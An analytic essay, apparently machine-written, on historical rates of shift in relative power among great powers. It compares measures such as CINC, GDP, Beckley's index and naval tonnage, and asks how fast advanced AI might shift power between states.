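# How fast power has shifted between nations, and how fast AI could shift it

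## What is being compared and why speed matters

A great power is a sovereign state with enough economic and military strength to influence events across the world. Diplomats began using the phrase around the Congress of Vienna of 1814–15, where Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia settled the affairs of Europe after the Napoleonic wars. Scholars have never agreed on exact criteria. The historian A. J. P. Taylor used strength for war as the test. The political scientist John Mearsheimer asks whether a state could put up a serious fight against the strongest state in an all-out conventional war. Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, considered population, territory, resources and political competence as well as military and economic strength. By any of these tests, the group of great powers has changed over time and once included Spain and Sweden.

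A state's place among the great powers depends on its relative power, which means its capabilities measured against those of other states, either as a share of the total or as a ratio to one rival. A state can therefore grow and still lose relative power. Suppose a country produces 30 units of output in a world that produces 100. Its output then rises by half, to 45, while the world's output doubles to 200. The country can afford a bigger navy than before, but its share of world output has fallen from 30 per cent to 22.5 per cent.

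The historian Paul Kennedy built his 1987 book, *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, on this idea. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux*, Kennedy (2023) repeats the two causes he gave then for shifts in power: societies grow at different rates, and breakthroughs in technology and organisation help some of them more than others. A reviewer in Reason's *Past Our Prime?* (1988) summarised his view that the United States was economically and militarily stronger in absolute terms than forty years before, but less powerful because other countries had gained more.

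Fast growth does not by itself shift relative power. An economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size if both grow at the same percentage rate, however high that rate is. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from this point. Relative power shifts when growth rates differ, and it shifts quickly only when they differ a lot.

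Overtaking is the moment when a rising state's measured power passes that of the leading state. Its timing therefore depends on how power is measured. Kennedy thinks China's total output may already exceed America's, but that America's military advantages remain considerable. Overtaking may already have happened if power is measured by output, but it could be a long way off if power is measured by aircraft carriers.

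### Size, speed and starting date

People arguing about AI and world power often confuse three largely unrelated quantities. The size of a shift is the amount of relative power that moves between nations, such as 20 percentage points of the world total. Its speed, or rate of shift, is the change in share per year, measured in percentage points. Its starting date is the year it begins.

CSET, a centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, considers industrialisation revolutionary because of the size of the change it eventually produced. That change came in waves over decades, and states gained or lost relative power according to how they adapted. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, similarly argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often moved the balance of power more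 than particular weapons did. So someone who thinks AI will matter as much as steam or electricity is making a claim about the size of the shift, which could still be slow.

The starting date is harder to keep separate from speed, because "soon" is easily mistaken for "fast". Much of the public debate is about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) discuss the date and the effects in separate chapters of *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*. They think AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and treat the speed and magnitude of any resulting power shift as a separate dispute. The shift would be slow if AGI arrived next year but took thirty years to spread through factories and armies, and fast if it arrived in 2060 but upended everything in eighteen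 months.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, shows how freely answers to the two questions can vary. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. James Fearon, also a political scientist, says his arguments about AGI's military effects do not depend critically on when it arrives.

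### The claim and the people who dispute it

The claim examined here is that relative power among the great powers has usually shifted over decades, and that advanced AI could shift it by comparable amounts within years or months. In a passage Kennedy likes to quote, Lenin called it "absolutely inconceivable" that the relative strength of the powers would stay the same for ten or 20 years. He was a revolutionary who wanted to show that nothing lasts, so he presumably considered this a short time.

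Brundage argues that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, and Forethought thinks the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. Negele and colleagues cite doubters including the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects modest economic gains from AI over ten years, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a fairly normal technology that organisations absorb slowly. Fearon is also doubtful, because he thinks nuclear weapons would still protect a state that had fallen far behind in everything else.

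Brundage draws his timescale from the AI industry, where the competitive balance between companies already changes from month to month. This is reasonable evidence of how fast the technology moves, but weaker evidence of how fast power shifts between states. A company can lose its lead within a week when a rival releases a new model, but a country that falls behind in AI still has its factories, ships and population.

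### AGI, intelligence explosions and decisive strategic advantage

People define AGI differently. The definitions in Kreps and colleagues mostly share three elements: performance at or beyond human level, a general range of tasks, and some autonomy. Negele and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at "most economically useful cognitive work". They also arrange the rival definitions as a possible sequence, in which AI automates AI research, then science more broadly, then cognitive work in general, and finally all work, including physical labour.

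The choice of AGI definition matters a good deal for a question about speed. Forethought has to count physical labour as part of AGI because its argument concerns whole economies. Brundage confines his forecast to work on computers and takes no position on robots. Two people could agree on the year AGI will arrive but mean technologies that would change an economy at very different rates.

A country needs about two decades to raise and educate a worker, which limits how quickly its economy can grow. AGI could loosen this limit, because anyone with the chips to run another copy of the software can add another worker. Forethought describes a loop that might follow, in which output is reinvested in machine labour, which produces more output to reinvest. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning that its percentage rate would rise over time. This loop is a hypothesis, and Forethought notes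 that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth very much.

An intelligence explosion is a projected period in which AI systems that do AI research make AI progress much faster. Tom Davidson, an analyst of advanced AI, describes it in the ECPS interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* as a runaway feedback loop that might compress decades of technological development into a few years. It matters for relative power mainly because it would magnify small leads. If one country's AI programme is six months behind another's, the gap at today's pace is six months of progress. If research in both countries ran ten times faster and the country behind still trailed by six calendar months, the gap would be five years of progress at today's pace.

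Pruet and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a single military technology. They imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster, so that ten years bring a century's worth of advances, and they note that no military organisation has experience of planning for that. But Fearon points out that a brilliant weapon design still has to pass through factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions before any army can use it. An intelligence explosion could therefore be very fast while the resulting shift in relative power was much slower.

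The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead, in technology and other things, large enough to allow complete world domination. The term refers only to the size of the lead, so a state could in principle reach it slowly. In his testimony *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre, a vice president of the research institute RAND, describes two developments that could move a state towards such a lead. One is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyber defences that it makes a disabling first cyber strike possible. The other is a systemic shift in the instruments of national power. Forethought explores a purely economic route, in which the leader attacks nobody and breaks no international norms.

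Speed matters because other states can affect whether a lead becomes decisive. If that takes thirty years, they have thirty years to copy the technology, combine against the leader or interfere. Forethought deliberately sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop one country from pulling ahead. This simplifies the economic argument, but it also removes the part of the problem that speed affects most directly.

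### What a state can do with time

A government that is losing relative power has to notice this before it can build up its own strength, look for allies, or bargain with the rising power. Noticing and responding both take time, and a faster shift in power does not by itself reduce the time needed.

Imagine two states, Avaria and Belmark, with a few small neighbours too weak to count. Avaria starts with 60 per cent of the total power and Belmark with 40. Belmark then gains 20 points at a steady rate, reversing their positions. In one version this takes 40 years, at half a point a year, and Belmark overtakes Avaria after 20 years. In the other it takes two years, at ten points a year, and Belmark overtakes Avaria after one year. Suppose also that in both countries a warship takes eight years from order to service, a serious treaty takes three years to negotiate, and elections are held every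 four years.

| | The shift takes 40 years | The shift takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| **What Avaria can do** | Watch the trend in yearly statistics and argue about it through ten elections; copy Belmark's methods; build several generations of warships; form an alliance with the neighbours and try it out in minor crises; negotiate, and renegotiate when the terms go stale | Redeploy the forces it already has; call on the friends it already has; cut off exports; attempt sabotage or threaten force; sign a hasty interim agreement |
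| **What Belmark can do** | Show over decades of conduct what it wants; accept concessions in stages; turn new wealth into a fleet and learn to use it | Conceal its progress or advertise it; promise restraint with no record to back the promise; rush new technology into service beside an old fleet |

In the two-year version, no ship that either side orders after the start is ready before the end, and a treaty would come a year too late. Avaria is left mostly with what it had on the first day, plus a few measures that are quick because they are hostile. The final division of power is the same in both versions, so a prediction that depends only on where the two states end up should hold in both, while one that depends on Avaria having time to respond might hold only in the slow version.

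Expectations also matter, even before power has shifted much. Pruet and colleagues argue that it is stabilising for a nation to believe it has time to develop a response to an AI-driven disruption, because it then has less reason to act first. Fear of an imminent disadvantage is destabilising, and at the extreme it makes preventive war look attractive.

The peaceful responses can take years, as they did in the Cold War. Brundage recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union reached a somewhat stable balance only after strategists had spent a long time working out ideas such as mutually assured destruction and diplomats had gradually built contacts and confidence. The two governments set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, and arms-control agreements with serious verification took years to research and negotiate. Fearon, who is much less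 worried about rival states having AGI, also thinks that defenders with conventional forces could find answers to AI-improved targeting, and that having time to build and adjust would help them.

Kreps thinks a slow transition to AGI may be more dangerous than a quick, visible one, because states miscalculate when they are unsure what their rivals can do, and a slow transition prolongs that uncertainty. Her argument depends on visibility as much as speed. She assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published evaluations, the scale of computing and similar signs, but concedes that a state hoping for a temporary edge might prefer secrecy. If Belmark hides what it is doing, a two-year shift leaves Avaria still uncertain and with less time to respond.

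She is right, though, that people can fail to notice even a long shift. Kennedy remembers that while everyone watched the Soviet Union decline around 1990, few people saw that Japan's economy was faltering too and that China had begun to rise. Avaria's government could be just as inattentive. But if it missed the first half of the slow shift, it would still have ten years before Belmark caught up, which is long enough to build a ship, whereas if it missed the first half of the fast one, it would have only six months.

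## Choosing a measure of power and computing its rate of change

Avaria and Belmark's starting shares of 60 and 40 per cent of the total power were made up for the example. To measure the power of real states, somebody has to decide what to count. Political scientists have tried several measures, and they give different results for both which state is ahead and how fast the lead is changing.

### People, steel and soldiers

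The usual choice is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which the political scientist J. David Singer created in 1963 for the Correlates of War project, a long-running effort to collect data about war. The current dataset, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, runs from 1816 to 2022. For each state and year it records six quantities: how many people the state has, how many of them live in cities, how much iron and steel it makes, how much energy it uses, how many soldiers it keeps and how much it spends on its armed forces. The score is the average of the state's shares of the six world totals:

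CINC = (population share + urban share + iron and steel share + energy share + personnel share + expenditure share) / 6

So a state with 20 per cent of the world's people, 15 per cent of its city-dwellers, 30 per cent of its steel, 20 per cent of its energy use, 10 per cent of its soldiers and 7 per cent of its military spending scores 17 per cent. The dataset gives this as 0.17, on a scale from zero to one.

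The measure's obvious weakness is that it weights its six indicators equally. Nobody has shown that one per cent of the world's steel is worth as much as one per cent of its soldiers, or that either was worth the same in 1880 as in 2020. The measure also gives heavy weight to numbers of people and leaves out nuclear weapons. In 2007 India scored 7.3 per cent and Russia 3.9, although Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads and India a small arsenal. The project warns in its notes that data quality varies greatly between states and years, and that quirks in each of the six indicators make comparison across time difficult, which is a problem for calculating rates of change.

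### Output, and output per head

Before CINC existed, some researchers used gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, explains that they did so because GDP reflects a country's capacity to build up military forces. A state's share of world GDP is its GDP divided by the total for all states. Official figures cover most countries only since the middle of the twentieth century, so for earlier years scholars rely on reconstructions by economic historians such as Angus Maddison. Comparisons also depend on which prices are used. China's economy is still smaller than America's at market exchange rates, but it is larger after adjusting for what money buys in each country (purchasing power parity).

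GDP was a very poor measure of the relative power of China and Britain in the early nineteenth century. By Maddison's estimates, China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820, some six times as much as Britain, yet Britain defeated China in the First Opium War two decades later. Most of China's output went to feeding its population, which left little for a fleet.

The political scientist Michael Beckley proposed a correction in 2018. His measure multiplies GDP by GDP per head, which is the same as squaring GDP and dividing by population:

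Beckley's measure = GDP × (GDP / population) = GDP² / population

GDP represents the size of a country's resources, and GDP per head represents how much is left over and how efficiently the country uses it. Multiplying the two gives a measure that can be calculated as far back as there are estimates of output and population. Britain's income per head in 1820 was nearly three times China's, so this measure reduces China's lead from about six to one in GDP to about two to one. That is an improvement on GDP alone, but it still wrongly puts China ahead.

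Multiplying GDP by income per head, as Beckley does, is a crude way to deduct the cost of feeding people. The textbook chapter describes a measure that deducts it directly, the surplus domestic product of Anders, Fariss and Markowitz, which is GDP minus the least a country must spend to keep its people alive. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units, one has ten people and the other has 50, and each person needs one unit to survive. The surpluses are 90 and 50, a ratio of 1.8 to one. Beckley's formula gives 1,000 and 200, a ratio of five to one.

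His measure also gives odd results when borders change. If the country with ten inhabitants annexes a poor province with ten more inhabitants and an output of 10 units, its total output rises to 110 but its score falls from 1,000 to 605. Losing two-fifths of its power seems too much, even if a poor province can perhaps be a burden.

### Ships and weapons

GDP and most of CINC measure what a state could turn into military power. Crisher and Souva's *Power at Sea* instead measures weapons that states already have, by adding up the tonnage of each navy's active warships from 1865 to 2011. A later update extends the data to 2020. A state's naval share is its tonnage divided by the world's. Apart from aircraft carriers, the data include only ships with at least 2,000 tons of displacement and five-inch guns, or 1,000 tons and three torpedo tubes.

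Rules like these can greatly affect a country's measured power. *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited* (Mandle, 2025) compares this dataset with an older one by George Modelski and William Thompson, who counted warships but left out submarines, cruisers and destroyers. Britain had 58 per cent of the world's sea power in 1865 on the older count and 28.5 per cent by tonnage. Switching from the older dataset to the newer one partway through a series could therefore make Britain's share appear to halve, even if its navy hadn't changed.

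Tonnage also overstates the power of old, heavy ships. Mandle points out that an ageing carrier such as the USS Nimitz adds a great deal to the American total, while a light modern vessel that could outgun a larger one adds little. And ships cannot take and hold territory, so a purely naval measure understates the power of any state whose strength is on land.

Mark Souva's index of Material Military Power, or MMP, is meant to fix this. Souva (2023), in *Material military power*, argues that common measures capture military power only indirectly, because they concentrate on latent resources and neglect major weapons. His index averages four components:

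MMP = (naval + air + land + missile and nuclear) / 4

The naval component is again tonnage. For air power, he weights aircraft by generation, so a modern fighter counts more than an old one. Land power is the number of armoured vehicles. For the missile and nuclear component, he grades states by the range of their ballistic missiles and the number of their nuclear weapons. Because these are grades rather than amounts, a state could add many warheads without changing its score. The published series covers 1865 to 2019, and Mandle uses values up to 2022.

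MMP ignores morale and foreign help. North Vietnam outlasted a far better armed United States. Ukraine had a tiny fraction of Russia's MMP in 2022, but it received about $62 billion in American military aid after the invasion.

Military spending is a poor substitute for counting equipment, as Modern War Institute's *How Do You Actually Measure Military Capability* shows using another index of medium and heavy equipment. In 2015 Russia accounted for 4 per cent of the world's military spending and 9.1 per cent of its capabilities, whereas Saudi Arabia accounted for over 5 per cent of the spending and around 1 per cent of the capabilities. This must be partly because Russia inherited Soviet tanks and aircraft that it did not have to buy in 2015.

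A government can double its military budget in a year but not its stock of ships, so measures based on weapons will tend to show slower shifts in power than measures based on spending, even for the same two countries.

### Which measure picks the winner

A good measure of power should usually identify the winner of a war. In Souva's tests, as reported by Mandle, the side with more MMP won 80 per cent of wars between two states. Military spending identified the winner in 75 per cent of cases, naval tonnage in 71 per cent, and Beckley's measure, net resources, in 69 per cent. In Beckley's own tests, on disputes and wars involving great powers over two centuries, his measure had performed better than gross ones such as total GDP. Random guessing would be right half the time, so all four measures have some value, but the differences between them are small. The gap between 75 and 80 per cent is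 two or three wars in fifty.

CINC did much worse in a different test. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, examined the capability ratio, which is one state's CINC score divided by the sum of both sides' scores. They found it "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarised disputes turn out. Mandle cites this as a finding about wars, but militarised disputes also include threats and shows of force. Most of them end with no winner, so their outcomes are harder to predict than those of wars. CINC's near-zero improvement over guessing therefore shouldn't be compared directly with MMP's 80 per cent.

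The formula seems to be more at fault than the data. Carroll and Kenkel applied machine learning to the same underlying figures and got a score that predicted disputes better by an order of magnitude. When they replaced the standard measure with this score in 18 earlier studies, the fit usually improved. So steel, soldiers and population do contain information about who prevails, but a plain average loses most of it. But the new score describes what would probably happen between two particular states. It does not give each state a share, so it cannot be converted directly into points of share per year.

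Tests of this kind check only whether a measure puts the right state on top. A measure could do that perfectly and still be useless for computing rates of change, if a gain of five points meant a great deal at one end of the scale and nothing at the other. Nobody has shown that a percentage point represents the same amount of power across the scale.

### China and the United States

In Mandle's data, China had 15.4 per cent of world CINC in 2002 and the United States had 15.3. Other work he cites suggests China may already have been ahead in 1995. China's lead then widened, but on the military measures it is far from overtaking the United States.

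| Measure | China | United States | US level divided by China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINC, 2016 | 23.1% | 13.3% | 0.6 |
| MMP, 2022 | 7.6% | 19.6% | 2.6 |
| Naval tonnage, 2020 | 9.5% | 40.8% | 4.3 |
| Military spending per soldier, 2016 | $62,168 | $437,691 | 7.0 |

Measured by CINC, this century's great transition of power, from the United States to China, happened peacefully decades ago, but measured by naval tonnage it has barely begun. Both readings are correct for their measure, because CINC counts population and steel production, where China leads, while tonnage reflects the United States' larger number of aircraft carriers.

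Every index has this problem, but some suit particular questions better than others. CINC has the longest annual record and responds to industrialisation, so it is a reasonable measure of slow changes in potential. MMP is better for asking whether a state could win a war next year. When rates from the two appear together, each should be labelled with its index.

### What the indices miss about AI

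If Belmark's laboratories finished an AGI, none of these measures would change the next day. New data centres would affect CINC through energy consumption, which has a weight of only one sixth. If they doubled Belmark's share of world energy use from 15 to 30 per cent, Belmark's CINC score would rise by two and a half points. A million copies of an AI engineer would not count as population. MMP would change only when new weapons arrived, and better software in an existing fighter would not change the aircraft's generation.

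GDP would include whatever the AI produced for sale. Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head, would quadruple if output doubled and the population stayed the same. That could be reasonable, since machine workers need no food, or it could be an accident of a formula designed for economies in which people do the work. We can't use the historical tests to decide, because there has never been an economy in which machines do the work instead.

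No index of national power with a long record includes computing power or the quality of the AI models that run on it, though an ideal index would count both directly. Computing power can be counted in principle, and a country's share of the world's AI chips would be a natural seventh component for CINC. But chips in one country often belong to a company from another, and the same chips accomplish more when the software improves. Model quality is even harder to count because test scores have no natural zero and no world total, so it makes little sense to say that a country has 40 per cent of the world's model quality. Analysts instead describe a country's lead in months, which is not a share.

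### From levels to rates

Once there is a series of shares, the simplest rate of shift is

rate = (share at the end − share at the start) / number of years

A state whose share of the world total rises from 10 to 16 per cent in 12 years has gained half a percentage point a year. Its share has also grown by 60 per cent, which is about 4 per cent a year compounded. A writer who says only that power rose by some "per cent a year" could mean either.

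Economic forecasts usually come as growth rates, so they need converting. If a state has a share s, its economy grows at rate g and the world's at rate w, then

change in share per year = s × (g − w)

A state that produces a quarter of world output and grows four percentage points faster than the world gains about one percentage point of share in the first year. A state with 2 per cent of world output and the same growth advantage gains less than a tenth of a point. A modest growth advantage therefore shifts the balance quickly only when the economy is large.

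Overtaking needs a different calculation. Call the leader's size divided by the challenger's R. The challenger grows at a continuous rate g1 and the leader at g2, so after t years the ratio has shrunk to R × e^(−(g1 − g2)t). It reaches one, and the two are equal, when

T = ln(R) / (g1 − g2)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a leader twice the challenger's size, ln(2) is about 0.693. The last column below assumes a world of only these two states, in which the challenger has to go from a third of the total to a half.

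| Challenger's growth advantage | Years to overtaking | Average shift in share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 35 | 0.5 points a year |
| 5 points | 14 | 1.2 points a year |
| 20 points | 3.5 | 4.8 points a year |

Only the difference between the growth rates matters, so a challenger growing at 22 per cent against the leader's 20 takes as long to catch up as one growing at 3 per cent against 1. The formula uses continuous rates, but growth figures in the news are annual. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of one plus the annual rate. The conversion makes little difference at ordinary speeds, since 5 per cent a year becomes 4.9, but it matters in AI scenarios. If the challenger's output grows by 30 per cent a year and the leader's by 3, subtracting the annual rates gives a gap of 27 points and an overtaking in 2.6 years. The correct gap is about 23 points, and overtaking takes three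 years.

When overtaking is slow, a small error in the gap changes the forecast a lot. The first row's two-point gap implies a wait of 35 years, but the wait is 69 years if the gap is really one point and 23 years if it is three. In the last row, an error of one point moves the date by only about two months. The forecast could still be wrong, because a 20-point gap may not last. If it lasts one year and then falls back to two points, overtaking comes after about 26 years. That is nine years sooner than with a constant two-point gap, a large change for one year of fast growth, but it still leaves a generation to respond.

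When the gap in growth rates changes over time, the challenger catches up once the yearly gaps add up to ln(R). This rule also covers superexponential growth. If a gap of two percentage points doubled every two years, a challenger half the leader's size would catch up in a little over seven years, and would by then be growing 26 points faster than the leader.

The choice of measure also affects how long a challenger takes to catch up with the leader. The growth rate of Beckley's measure is twice the GDP growth rate, minus the population growth rate. Suppose a challenger has just matched the leader's GDP, has four times as many people, and keeps a two-point advantage in annual GDP growth, while both populations grow at the same rate. On Beckley's measure, the challenger is still behind by four to one. Its growth advantage on that measure is four points, so it needs another 35 years to catch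 up.

The formula can also overturn a conclusion drawn from straight lines. In Mandle's figures, American military spending per soldier rose from $221,915 in 2000 to $437,691 in 2016, and Chinese spending from $14,946 to $62,168. He writes that the United States seems to be widening the gap, which is true in dollars. If his straight lines continue, adding $13,229 a year for the United States and $2,598 for China, China never catches up. But the ratio of American to Chinese spending per soldier fell from about 15 to seven, because Chinese spending grew by roughly 8.9 per cent a year and American by 4.2. At those rates China would draw level about 42 years after 2016. I doubt that growth would stay steady for 42 years, but a straight-line forecast is no better justified, and anyone who uses one should say so.

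### A misplaced decimal point

Published rates of change can be wrong even though the arithmetic is easy. Mandle fitted straight lines to the power of the United States and China since 2000, and to that of Britain and Germany from 1885 to 1914. He reports that China's share of CINC rose by an average of ".05 percent" a year. But his own figures show it rising from 15.4 per cent in 2002 to 23.1 per cent in 2016. That is 7.7 points in 14 years, or 0.55 points a year, which is 11 times the printed rate.

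The other rates show the same pattern.

| Series | Start and end of period | Implied points a year | Printed, in "percent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, CINC, 2002–16 | 15.4 to 23.1 | +0.55 | +0.05 |
| United States, CINC, 2002–16 | 15.3 to 13.3 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Britain, CINC, 1885–1914 | 21.6 to 13.8 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| Germany, CINC, 1885–1914 | 11.4 to 15.8 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| China, naval tonnage, 2000–20 | 4.8 to 9.5 | +0.24 | +0.02 |

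All the printed rates are about a tenth of what they should be. I suspect somebody converted a slope of 0.005, on a scale from zero to one, to 0.05 per cent by moving the decimal point one place instead of two. His forecasts don't contain this error. He expects China to have 14.2 per cent of world tonnage in 2040, which matches a share of 9.5 per cent in 2020 growing by 0.235 points a year. The printed rate would give 9.9 per cent.

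Multiplying all the results by ten does not fully correct them, because a fitted line need not match the two end points and the printed figures are heavily rounded. Mandle gives .01 as the yearly rise in both Germany's MMP before 1914 and China's since 2000, and counts this as a similarity, but calculated from the end points, the rises were about 0.24 points a year for Germany and about 0.10 for China. He also gives the American lead in MMP as 27.2 points, having added 19.6 and 7.6 instead of subtracting. The correct figure, which he gives elsewhere, is 12 points.

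This matters little to readers who want only the direction of change, which the paper gets right, but it matters a great deal for a comparison with AI. A projected shift of five points a year is about nine times as fast as China's rise in CINC, but it would look a hundred times as fast if compared with the printed figure.

### Bad data, wars and borders

An error in the raw data can be worse, because it may look like a real change in power. An earlier version of the CINC dataset gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000, when the correct figure was 1.004 million. When Correlates of War corrected this entry, one of 72,000, Russia's score for that year fell from 11 per cent to 5 per cent. Russia's score in 2007 was 3.9 per cent, so the uncorrected data showed a decline of about one percentage point a year from 2000, while the true decline was under 0.2 points a year. The error also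 inflated the world total of military personnel, which lowered every other country's share.

In the year-by-year changes, the mistake would have appeared as a gain of about six points followed immediately by an equal loss. A search for the fastest shifts on record looks for extreme values, so it will tend to pick up typing errors. Any one-year jump therefore needs to be checked in the six components before it is explained.

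Longer windows reduce the effect of such errors, but they also hide real bursts. If a 20-point shift happened within two years, its average over a 20-year window would be one point a year, and it would look like an ordinary rise. Britain lost 0.27 points of CINC a year between 1885 and 1914, at a similar rate before and after 1900. Germany's gain sped up, from 0.12 points a year before 1900 to 0.19 afterwards.

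A war at the start or end of a window can distort the measured rate of change. Mandle notes that the outbreak of war in 1914 suddenly raised both British and German capabilities as industry turned to war production, so a window ending in 1914 mixes a peacetime trend with the start of mobilisation. His figures for spending per soldier are also distorted by a change of currency. The dataset records military spending in pounds before 1914 and in dollars from then on, when a pound was worth almost five dollars. This accounts for much of the apparent rise in British spending per soldier from £149 in 1885 to £3,156 in 1914, nearly all of which comes at the very end. The change doesn't affect CINC, because CINC uses each state's share of a single year's total and the currency cancels out.

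Border changes can also shift measured power. When the Soviet Union broke up, its successor's share fell by whatever the other republics took with them. That was a real loss to Moscow, but it does not measure growth inside Russia. New states can also lower other states' scores. CINC counts only recognised members of the state system, so a colony's independence can enlarge the world total. Suppose a new state adds 15 per cent to the world's counted population. A state that had 20 per cent of that population now has 17.4, and its CINC score drops by 0.4 points even though no country's population has changed. That is nearly as much as China gained in an average year. Keeping the list of states fixed avoids this problem, as does comparing two rivals' GDPs directly, since a third state cannot affect that ratio.

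Estimates of past GDP can also change when actual output has not. In 2007, new price comparisons led the World Bank to cut its estimate of China's output at purchasing power parity by about 40 per cent. Cutting a challenger's estimated GDP by that much multiplies the leader's relative size by 1.67. This delays the projected date of overtaking by ten years if the challenger grows five percentage points a year faster than the leader, and by 25 years if it grows two points faster.

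These series are all yearly, which limits what they could show about a fast shift. If power moved between two states over eighteen months, the shift would span only two or three entries, and those might be published years after it ended. In December 2026, someone using version 7.0 of the CINC data has no figures later than 2022.

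## How fast power has moved between great powers in peacetime

Three datasets go back far enough to show how great powers have risen. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing from 1750 onwards, and Kennedy's 1987 book relies heavily on his estimates. The other two datasets are Maddison's GDP estimates, adjusted for purchasing power, and CINC. The CINC levels used here come from Mandle. The table shows the six main rises since the Industrial Revolution.

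| Case | Measure | Share of world total | Years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Manufacturing | 1.9% (1750) to 22.9% (1880) | 130 | +0.16 |
| Britain | GDP | 5.2% (1820) to 9.0% (1870) | 50 | +0.08 |
| United States | Manufacturing | 14.7% (1880) to 32.0% (1913) | 33 | +0.52 |
| United States | GDP | 8.9% (1870) to 18.9% (1913) | 43 | +0.23 |
| United States | CINC | 18.8% (1900) to 20.6% (1914) | 14 | +0.13 |
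| Germany | Manufacturing | 8.5% (1880) to 14.8% (1913) | 33 | +0.19 |
| Germany | GDP | 6.5% (1870) to 8.7% (1913) | 43 | +0.05 |
| Germany | CINC | 11.4% (1885) to 15.8% (1914) | 29 | +0.15 |
| Soviet Union | Manufacturing | 5.3% (1928) to 9.0% (1938) | 10 | +0.37 |
| Japan | Manufacturing | 2.9% (1953) to 8.8% (1973) | 20 | +0.30 |
| Japan | GDP | 3.0% (1950) to 7.8% (1973) | 23 | +0.21 |
| China | GDP | 4.9% (1978) to 15.1% (2003) | 25 | +0.41 |
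| China | CINC | 15.4% (2002) to 23.1% (2016) | 14 | +0.55 |

"Peacetime" is a loose description, because Britain spent more than twenty of those 130 years fighting France, and Japan started from the ruins left by the war in 1945. But none of these countries gained most of its share by devastating a rival in war.

The table covers the countries that rose the most, and their median rate is about 0.2 points a year. At that rate, a country would need almost a century to gain 20 points. France's share of world manufacturing stayed between 4 and 8 per cent from 1750 to 1938. Belmark's slow rise, at half a point a year, would have been one of the fastest in the table.

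### Britain, the United States and Germany

Britain industrialised first, but its share of world manufacturing rose by only 2.4 percentage points between 1750 and 1800, or 0.05 points a year. Its share rose fastest between 1830 and 1860, from 9.5 to 19.9 per cent, or 0.35 points a year. By 1860 Britain had only just caught up with China, which had 19.7 per cent according to a table of the same estimates in Macmillan's textbook *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. Britain had by then already beaten China in one war and was finishing a second.

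Britain's share of world GDP rose by under four percentage points in the half-century to 1870, much less than its share of world manufacturing. Most of the world's output was still food and other basic goods, which the big agrarian countries produced in large quantities. Manufacturing is probably the better guide to military potential in this period, because factories made the guns and steamships, but it exaggerates the shift in shares of the world economy.

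The two measures also give different dates for when the United States overtook Britain. American GDP passed British GDP in the early 1870s. American manufacturing output passed Britain's in about 1892, based on a straight line between Bairoch's figures for 1880 and 1900. The United States was ahead on CINC by 1900, with 18.8 per cent to Britain's 17.8, but it did not have the larger navy until the Second World War. In 1915 it had 12 per cent of the world's naval tonnage, although it produced about a third of the world's manufactures. The dates for the different measures therefore span roughly 70 years.

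Germany rose more slowly than the United States. Its share of manufacturing grew by 0.24 percentage points a year from 1880 to 1900, but by only 0.12 from 1900 to 1913. Its CINC score, however, rose faster after 1900, though mobilisation in 1914 may account for some of that. Germany passed Britain on CINC between 1904 and 1905, and in manufacturing between 1900 and 1913.

The size of Germany's industrial lead over Britain in 1913 is uncertain. Bairoch estimates that Germany had 14.8 per cent of world manufacturing and Britain 13.6. Other estimates, in tables published by Fordham University, put Germany at 17.7 per cent of world industrial production and Britain at 14.0. The two German figures differ by 2.9 percentage points, which Germany took about 15 years to gain at its average pace.

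Britain's alarm at a rising power depended on more than how fast that power grew. In ChinaTalk's interview *Paul Kennedy on Great Powers*, Kennedy describes how the newspaper owner Lord Northcliffe toured the Ruhr's steelworks in about 1908 and wrote home that the chimneys were gun barrels pointing at England. American industry had grown much faster but caused no such alarm, which Kennedy attributes partly to distance, a common language and similar politics. Germany was also building a battle fleet less than a day's steaming from the English coast.

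### The Soviet Union and Japan

Soviet industrialisation is the hardest case to measure. Stalin's first five-year plan began in 1928, and on Bairoch's figures the Soviet share of world manufacturing rose from 5.3 to 9.0 per cent over the next ten years. Another table in Kennedy's book shows a rise from 5.0 per cent in 1929 to 17.6 per cent in 1938, or 1.4 points a year, almost four times the rate on Bairoch's figures. Soviet production statistics of the 1930s exaggerated growth, so the lower figure is more believable, but the higher one is still a candidate for the fastest peacetime shift.

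GDP estimates also suggest a large shift, partly because of the Depression. On Maddison's figures, the Soviet economy grew from 29 per cent of the size of the American economy in 1928 to about half its size in 1938. Soviet output grew by 5.6 per cent a year over that decade, while American output ended it almost exactly where it began. If American output had grown by 3 per cent a year, the ratio would have reached only about 38 per cent. The actual ratio fell back to 45 per cent by 1940 as the American economy recovered.

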